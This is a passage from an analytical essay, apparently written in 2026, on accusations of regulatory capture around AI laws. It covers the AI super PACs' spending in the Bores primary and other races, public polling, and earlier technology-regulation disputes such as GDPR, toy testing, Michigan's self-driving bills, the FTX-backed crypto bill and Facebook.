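Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its main target. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) describe what followed in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Bores warned that the attack would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and he became nationally known as an underdog fighting the technology industry. Groups with funding from Anthropic then stepped in to support him, and Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million.

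According to Transformer's December count, Public First's Democratic arm had spent $15 million supporting Bores. This was nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him and more than half of what the Public First network spent on candidates.

Bores still lost the Democratic primary on June 23. With 94 percent of scanners reporting, the unofficial count gave Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, 39 percent, Bores 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg 11 percent (PoliticsNY, *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Governor Hochul and Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, had endorsed Lasher. City & State (2026) nevertheless listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

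Leading the Future defeated Bores, who had written a law it disliked, but the winner, Lasher, may vote much as Bores would have. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, so voters weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

It is also unclear whether the attacks reduced Bores's vote. The day before the primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that they had failed and that he had gained support since they began. She could be right even though he lost, because the effect depends on what share he would have won without the fight, and the spending totals don't show that. The fight gained him 10 points if he would have won 25 percent as a little-known assemblyman, but it kept him out of Congress if he would have won 42 percent.

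### The other results

The table lists some of the other races in which the AI networks spent at least $500,000. The amounts come from the two trackers and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 4th House district | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (D) | She won the primary |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | She lost in November |
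| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | He lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | He lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | She lost in November |

Public First's money helped Foushee in a primary that she won by just over 1,000 votes. *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026), an article reposted by Salisbury CND, says that AI spending "almost surely decided the race". It may have, but in a race that close, many other things could have decided it, including Foushee's advantage as the incumbent.

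The November losses are just as hard to interpret. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night, so the money may have hurt her. But Democrats also won Senate races in Ohio, Iowa, Maine, Texas and Kansas, and Republicans backed by both AI networks lost. A national swing against Republicans would explain much of this. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece in *In These Times*, attributes more to the money than the results support.

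The networks also avoided most of the races that could have tested their influence. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Spending on safe seats produces an impressive record of wins but doesn't change who is elected.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, which said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

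### Rival front groups

Each network's critics call it a front for industry. The article about Foushee's race calls Public First's Democratic arm a "front group" for Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz had earlier described many safety groups as part of a well-funded effort to protect incumbents. Public First called the midterm results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although its largest known supporter is an AI company.

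When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies were meant to benefit it or hold back smaller developers, pointing out that transparency rules would apply only to companies with the most powerful models. How Public First acts when it disagrees with Anthropic is a better test of whether it is a front than the company's denial. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, attacked the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act four months before Anthropic's draft bill, which also proposed preemption, was leaked. This is some evidence that Carson doesn't take instructions from the company, although he and Anthropic agree on most other things.

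Leading the Future's aims are close to what its largest donors want. Andreessen Horowitz has argued against state AI laws since at least 2025, and the network campaigns for a federal law that would override them. The network says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. That position is respectable, but it would be more convincing if the network had backed a specific federal bill with binding safety duties.

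Leading the Future's advertisements were often about issues other than the RAISE Act. The network attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores had quit over that work, and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's donors. Some Democrats may have voted against Bores because of immigration rather than the RAISE Act, so his defeat is a poor measure of what voters thought of the act.

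One advertisement did use a form of the capture accusation, with politicians rather than companies as the supposed beneficiaries. White reports that in Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group spent only $81,000 on the race, and its candidate lost.

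### What the public thinks

Polls consistently find that Americans want more regulation of AI. In its February statement, Anthropic cited one in which 69 percent said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". A company asking for regulation has reason to pick a favorable poll, but pollsters without that interest have found much the same. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far.

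The same Pew survey helps explain the appeal of the capture accusation. Fifty-nine percent of respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Many people therefore want stricter rules but distrust both the companies that would help write them and the officials who would enforce them. Both opponents of a bill and people who want it to be stronger can appeal to this distrust.

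A 2026 survey of 2,035 adults, conducted for Politico by the firm Public First (separate from the super PAC of the same name), found that 44 percent thought AI was developing too fast and nearly two-thirds wanted strict oversight by Congress. Only 9 percent of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, according to Particle.news' *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million as Polls Show Voter Distrust*. Most voters therefore can't have held the network's support against a candidate unless somebody told them about it, as Bores did in Manhattan.

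None of these polls measured how people's opinion of a bill changes when they learn that an AI company supports it. The best way to find out would be an experiment in which two randomly assigned groups get the same description of a bill, but only one is told about the endorsement. Research on other industries offers some indirect evidence.

In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures about insurance, and most rejected the measure that insurers had sponsored. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls and published the results in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). Voters who knew few details but knew which measures the insurance industry supported voted much like people who had learned the details. Knowing the industry's position seems to have helped them decide, but the study was not an experiment, and those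 voters may have differed from others in other ways.

Insurance companies were also mostly on the same side. In AI, a voter might hear that Anthropic supports a bill and Andreessen Horowitz opposes it, so "the industry's position" would be little help. A voter who distrusts both companies would need some other reason to support or oppose the bill.

In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described companies' voluntary environmental programs to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, especially when every company in the industry took part. If people react to AI companies' safety promises in the same way, the promises could weaken demand for binding rules. The experiments don't show that companies would also weaken demand by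 endorsing a binding rule.

### Legislators and companies

The prospect of attack ads may have frightened some legislators, but not enough of them to stop the state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would begin its work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Within a year, all but Ohio had enacted frontier AI laws. The day after Bores lost his primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". The threat of attack ads may still have had less visible effects, such as deterring legislators from introducing bills.

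Company money can also reward legislators who want strong rules. Public First's Republican arm spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who later became the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. The network aims to support people who already favor regulation, so its spending is not necessarily why she sponsored the bill. The bill would also give Anthropic stricter duties than the company's own draft proposed, so helping Maloy would have been an unlikely way for Anthropic to seek a law that barely constrained it.

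The capture accusation doesn't seem to have discouraged Anthropic from supporting bills. In the year after Sacks's attack of October 2025, it endorsed the Illinois audits and gave Public First Action $40 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes how it also set up a conventional PAC, which can give employees' voluntary contributions directly to candidates. But Anthropic built its reputation on safety and may be unusually willing to accept the criticism. A company with less to gain from that reputation might decide not to endorse a bill to avoid the criticism, and outsiders would never learn that it had considered doing so.

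The campaign spending has probably made endorsements more awkward. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. A legislator who accepts a company's endorsement now has to consider whether voters will connect it with the super PACs. The company could instead send its suggestions privately, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, but then voters would know less about who had influenced the law.

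## What earlier technology-regulation fights show

Carmakers, a crypto exchange, Facebook and the toy company Mattel have all faced a version of the regulatory capture accusation now made against AI companies. Enough time has passed to see what became of the disputed rules. Good measurements of the effect on competition exist only for Europe's data-protection law. For the other rules, the evidence is their wording and what people said and did at the time.

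| Dispute | Who made the charge | What changed in the rules | Evidence that smaller rivals lost out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (2018) | Advertising-technology firms and publishers | Little | Measured rise in concentration, mostly short-lived |
| US toy-testing law (2008) | Small toy makers | Relief for small-batch makers in 2011 | Higher costs per toy and at least one withdrawal from the market |
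| Michigan's self-driving bills (2016) | Google and Uber | A second way for companies to qualify | The wording of the drafts, but no measured effect |
| Federal crypto bill (2022) | Developers of decentralized finance | A draft exemption for software publishers | None, because the bill never became law |
| Facebook's calls for regulation (2019–2021) | A US senator and digital rights groups | Size thresholds in Europe, with no clear link to the charge | None |

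These five cases cannot show how often capture accusations are true, since they are well known because somebody complained loudly. The table would not include a rule that kept out a company that never complained, or a bill whose opponents made a baseless accusation that people soon forgot.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, requires organizations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It applies to firms of almost every size, and organizations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt only from some record-keeping. Before the law took effect, advertising-technology firms and publishers warned that it would strengthen Google and Facebook, which could afford the lawyers and ask their own users for consent.

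Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this prediction in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Websites use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and play videos. The researchers recorded the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for EU visitors before and after the law took effect. Within a week, vendor use had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent.

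Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. Two vendors that split a market equally score 0.50, and two that split it 70 to 30 score 0.58, which is 16 percent higher. The rise in concentration after GDPR came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and from gains in the relative shares of Google and Facebook.

A large vendor can gain market share even while it loses customers. Suppose one vendor serves 600 websites and a smaller one serves 400. If those numbers fall to 560 and 290 after a new law, total use drops by 15 percent, but the larger vendor's share rises from 60 to 66 percent.

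By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, although they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but few would explain such a sudden drop in the week the law took effect.

Other studies found mixed effects. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Christian Peukert and colleagues, 2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites, also found that concentration rose, with Google losing less than its competitors. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Internet Interconnection* (Ran Zhuo and colleagues, 2021) found no visible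 effect on agreements between the networks that carry internet traffic. Those networks handle much less personal data than an advertising firm does, so this result doesn't directly contradict the others.

The critics seem to have been right that GDPR gave the largest firms an advantage, but that doesn't mean that Google and Facebook captured the law, because the firms hadn't asked for that advantage. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law. In 2013 a website called LobbyPlag showed that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments from papers by Amazon, eBay and other companies.

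American frontier AI laws are much narrower than GDPR, so they are unlikely to have the same effect on most small companies. But GDPR also made websites responsible for how they shared data, which gave them a reason to prefer well-known vendors. If an AI law made hospitals and banks responsible for the models they used, they might choose OpenAI or Google over a start-up for the same reason. Exempting the start-up from the law wouldn't solve this, because its customers would still bear the risk.

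### The toy-testing law

In 2007 Mattel recalled about two million toys because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which the House passed 424 to 1 and President Bush signed in August 2008. The act lowered the limits on lead and required manufacturers to have outside laboratories test their children's products.

Testing a toy design costs the same however many toys the company sells. If testing a wooden train costs $1,000, a workshop that makes 200 pays $5 per train, while a company that makes a million pays a tenth of a cent. Small makers and shops formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for changes. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 because of the testing costs.

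The charge that the law favored Mattel rested partly on a clause that let manufacturers test products in their own laboratories. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had to find that such a laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an outside one and was safe from pressure by the company. In 2009 the commission approved laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law. Any manufacturer could apply, but very few small ones could afford a laboratory, so the rest had to pay an outside one. The clause therefore benefited manufacturers unequally, but to show capture, a critic would also need evidence that Mattel had obtained the clause and that its laboratories were less reliable.

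The commission postponed much of the testing requirement in early 2009. In August 2011 Congress gave relief to small-batch manufacturers, defined as those with no more than $1 million in yearly sales of consumer products. The relief applied to any product of which they made no more than 7,500 units. The commission had to find cheaper tests for these manufacturers, or exempt them if it couldn't. The relief did not cover the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, small parts and unsafe cribs.

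Small makers still had to obey the same limits on lead. The amendment only spared them some of the cost of proving their compliance through an outside laboratory. Congress could have exempted them from the limits too, but that would have exposed children to more lead to save money on tests.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which legislators accepted the complaint about small firms and fixed a law without abandoning its purpose. It is weaker evidence about market share, because the commission delayed so many of the tests that the original rules never applied in full to most small makers, and nobody can say how many of them would have closed if they had.

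A law could treat small AI developers the same way, excusing them from an outside audit but not from the duty to take reasonable care. But the 7,500-unit limit also protects the public, because a workshop's defective toy can reach only a few thousand children. AI has no equivalent limit, since people can copy a small developer's open-weight model any number of times.

### Michigan's self-driving bills

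*Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* (Korosec, 2016) quotes Kirk Steudle, the head of the state's transportation department, as saying that General Motors and other established carmakers developed the bills. The companies presented the bills to his department and to Senator Mike Kowall, who introduced them in May 2016.

One of the bills created "SAVE projects", in which a company could run a fleet of driverless taxis for the public. Only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" could take part. The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill 995 (substitute S-2 as passed by the Senate)* (2016) defines this as a company that had already made and distributed cars in the United States that met federal safety standards. General Motors qualified, but Google and Uber did not.

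Senators had already widened the package somewhat before passing it in September, allowing other companies to run a taxi network if a manufacturer supplied or controlled the cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal expert on self-driving cars, could not tell from the text whether a technology company would need a carmaker as a partner or could simply buy the cars. In Robohub's *Michigan's automated driving bills* (2016), he also pointed out that the original draft did not expressly forbid other driverless taxis. But it gave carmakers a clear legal right and left everyone else in doubt, which could be enough to discourage investors.

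John Krafcik, who ran Google's self-driving project, wrote to a House committee on September 13 asking it to change the definitions. Auto Service World's *Google Seeks Amendment To Michigan Driverless Car Bills* reports that he feared the word "distributed" could exclude Google because it did not sell cars. A week later, the committee recommended a new version.

The final law added a second way to count as a manufacturer. According to Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017), a company had to meet three conditions:

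- It had made automated vehicles in the United States that met federal safety standards.
- It had driven automated vehicles at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver.
- It had at least $10 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee.

Google's project, which became Waymo that December, had driven more than 2.5 million miles by early 2017, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*. A newcomer with 20 test cars, each driving 25,000 miles a year, would have needed two years to reach a million miles. The amendment therefore let in Google, the strongest challenger, but kept a barrier for weaker ones.

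Steudle said that Google and Uber were comfortable with the new wording. Uber still objected to the bill's "anti-tech protectionist elements", although it said the changes resolved many of them. Smith called the final text "still a mess". The objections did little to reduce support for the bill. *2016 Senate Bill 995 / Public Act 332* (2016) records that the Senate passed the first version 36–0, the House passed the amended one 105–2, and the Senate accepted the amended version 37–0.

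General Motors said the limits were about safety. Its lobbyist Harry Lightsey told Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, that one unsafe company could damage public acceptance of the technology. This is a real risk, but the law was badly designed to prevent it. A carmaker could certify its own eligibility, and no state official had to approve its fleet. A carmaker's experience of selling ordinary cars was also little evidence that its software could drive one. The million-mile condition was at least related to the technology, but the law required it only of companies that had not sold cars.

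Evidence of intent grew stronger in 2017, when similar bills appeared in other states. Lightsey denied that the company was behind them, but legislators in several states told Lowy that its lobbyists had asked them to sponsor the bills. Michael Zalewski, who sponsored one in Illinois, told Fox Business the same. Most of these bills lacked the compromise for technology companies, though accounts differ about the Illinois one. A law firm warned in Law360 (2017) that the manufacturer-only wording could keep Nvidia, Bosch, Microsoft and Uber from competing on their own.

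An established employer can offer legislators local investment as well as campaign contributions. Several sponsors had received between $2,000 and $3,500 from General Motors, which is weak evidence of influence. A Maryland senator gave a better explanation when he said he hoped the company would expand a factory near Baltimore. Its lobbyists had told him that it would look more favorably on the state if the law allowed self-driving cars.

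The charge was more successful outside Michigan. Carmakers were not united behind General Motors, as Ford and Volvo joined Waymo, Uber and Lyft in a coalition against the bills. A Colorado legislator refused to introduce one because she didn't want to "pick winners and losers". WABE's *Georgia Among First States To Allow Self-Driving Cars* reports that Georgia removed the restriction. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474* (2017), the state's final law, required insurance of $5 million per incident but did not require the operator to be a carmaker. The insurance rule was due to expire in July 2021, after a review of whether to change it.

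In December 2024 GM, which had lobbied for the restriction, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work of Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary (GM, 2024). Waymo, which had written to complain about the restriction, began testing cars without drivers in downtown Detroit in October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, 2026). The final law evidently did not keep Waymo out. But this doesn't show whether the original draft would have, since Waymo might have found a carmaker to supply its cars.

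The dispute was about who could run driverless taxis, and it had little effect on how safe they had to be. Some opponents wanted a professional driver in every automated car on public roads, but the law allowed cars with nobody inside. The carmakers and the technology companies both wanted permissive rules, so settling their dispute did not help people who wanted stricter ones. Axios' *Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions* (April 2026) still described authority over Waymo as fragmented, with local police enforcing traffic laws and the federal government regulating vehicle safety.

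Frontier AI laws resemble the Michigan drafts less than critics might expect. California's SB 53 puts extra duties on large companies rather than giving them a privilege, as the drafts did for established companies. A closer match would be a licensing law that required a record of running frontier models safely, which a newcomer could not have. Legislators considering a license could learn from the million-mile rule by checking which companies besides the leading ones would qualify.

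### Bankman-Fried's crypto bill

In August 2022 Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which would have let the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulate the trading of Bitcoin and similar assets. The head of the Blockchain Association, a trade group, told Fortune (2022) that Sam Bankman-Fried and his exchange, FTX, were the "driving force" behind the bill.

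Developers of decentralized finance, or DeFi, feared that the bill would exclude them. A DeFi exchange such as Uniswap is software that lets people trade directly with each other, without a company holding their money. The bill would have required trading platforms to register, keep records for five years, appoint a chief compliance officer and protect customers' funds. FTX could meet these requirements, but a developer who had published a program and no longer controlled it could not. Critics therefore called the bill a de facto ban, according to CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022).

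One advocate, known as PaperImperium, said that centralized companies were trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". The Block's *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill* reports that the disagreement surfaced at a dinner for crypto lobbyists in Washington that October. Bankman-Fried defended the bill there and later said he would not oppose the community's strategy. Some critics did not run competing projects, including two Cato Institute analysts, Schulp and Solowey (2022). Their *DeFi Must Be Defended* welcomed the bill's treatment of Bitcoin but sided with the developers.

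The sponsors had begun to respond before FTX failed. A leaked draft exempted anyone who "develops or publishes software" from one of the main definitions. Blockworks' *Leaked Draft of US Congress’ ‘DeFi Killer’ Bill Sparks Debate* reports that Bankman-Fried said the bill would protect customers without endangering DeFi, but Alliance DAO, a start-up accelerator, thought projects would still have to give up decentralization.

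FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The bill's sponsors promised to continue, and Boozman said the collapse showed why the rules were needed. The Block's *Bankman-Fried-backed bill to feature in Congress' first FTX hearing* (2022) reported that other senators were less sure. The bill died when that Congress ended. The accusation and the scandal both hurt it, but neither was necessarily decisive, because a lobbyist had told The Block before the collapse that its chances of passing that year were slim.

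The bill Bankman-Fried supported would also have banned exchanges from mixing customers' money with their own, which is part of what he was accused of doing. He may have expected weak enforcement, or thought the advantage over DeFi was worth the risk. Either way, his dishonesty was a poor guide to whether that rule was good.

Later bills treated DeFi developers much better. The House passed one in May 2024 and another, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025. Both exempted people who only write or publish DeFi software from the main registration rules but kept the government's power to prosecute fraud. By September 2026, when the Senate was about to hold a procedural vote on the CLARITY Act, the main fights were over crypto's relationship with banks, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026).

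The developers' argument probably influenced these exemptions, but so did money. By 2024, the crypto industry was one of the largest spenders in congressional elections. Andreessen Horowitz, a major contributor to that spending, had invested in Uniswap, so it benefited from an exemption that began as protection against one wealthy company.

Open-weight AI developers are in much the same position as DeFi developers, because neither can control what they have released. The exemption also has a similar drawback. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, estimated that thieves stole $3.8 billion in crypto in 2022, more than four-fifths of it from DeFi projects. An important political difference is that the largest AI companies mostly opposed SB 1047, whereas a leading exchange was the main promoter of the crypto bill. Anthropic's leaked draft is a closer comparison, though it was aimed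 at large developers and would have left small ones mostly alone.

### Facebook's calls for regulation

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He also wanted more countries to adopt laws like GDPR. Two years later he told a House hearing that platforms should keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they had adequate systems for removing unlawful material. He suggested that what counted as adequate could depend on a platform's size.

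Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the immunity law, argued that weakening it would cement Facebook's dominance, and digital rights groups agreed. Their reasoning was plausible. Facebook said in 2020 that it had 35,000 people working on safety and security, so a law requiring such work would have cost it little extra, while a new social network might have had to hire moderators before it had any revenue. Zuckerberg's suggestion about size could have addressed much of this concern, but Congress did not adopt his plan, so nobody can measure its effects.

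When Facebook published its ideas on regulating content in February 2020, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, thought they would require too little of the company. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act that December, and the EU adopted it in 2022.

The act reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess the risks they create, hire independent auditors every year and pay for their own supervision. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual revenue are exempt from most of the duties specific to platforms. Facebook and Instagram were on the first list of very large services in April 2023.

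The thresholds address the accusation that regulation would protect Facebook, but there is little evidence that lawmakers adopted them because of it. The EU often exempts small firms from its rules, and officials already wanted to make the biggest platforms more accountable.

Counting users also causes disputes. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its place on the list because only part of its website sold other companies' products. The Commission had counted more than 83 million users, and Zalando argued that far fewer of them had seen those products. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, partly because Zalando could not distinguish the users who had seen them from those who had not.

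Facebook's enthusiasm for regulation did not last. In January 2025 Zuckerberg complained that Europe had more and more laws "institutionalizing censorship", and in October the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act. Like OpenAI's changes of position, this shows that a company's general call for regulation is a poor guide to which laws it will accept. It doesn't prove that Facebook's earlier appeals were insincere, since the politics of content moderation had also changed.

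A user threshold makes sense for social networks because a harmful post usually does more damage when more people see it. It would work less well for frontier AI, because a model with few users could still be dangerous if one of them used it to attack a hospital's computers, or if the developer lost control of it before release.
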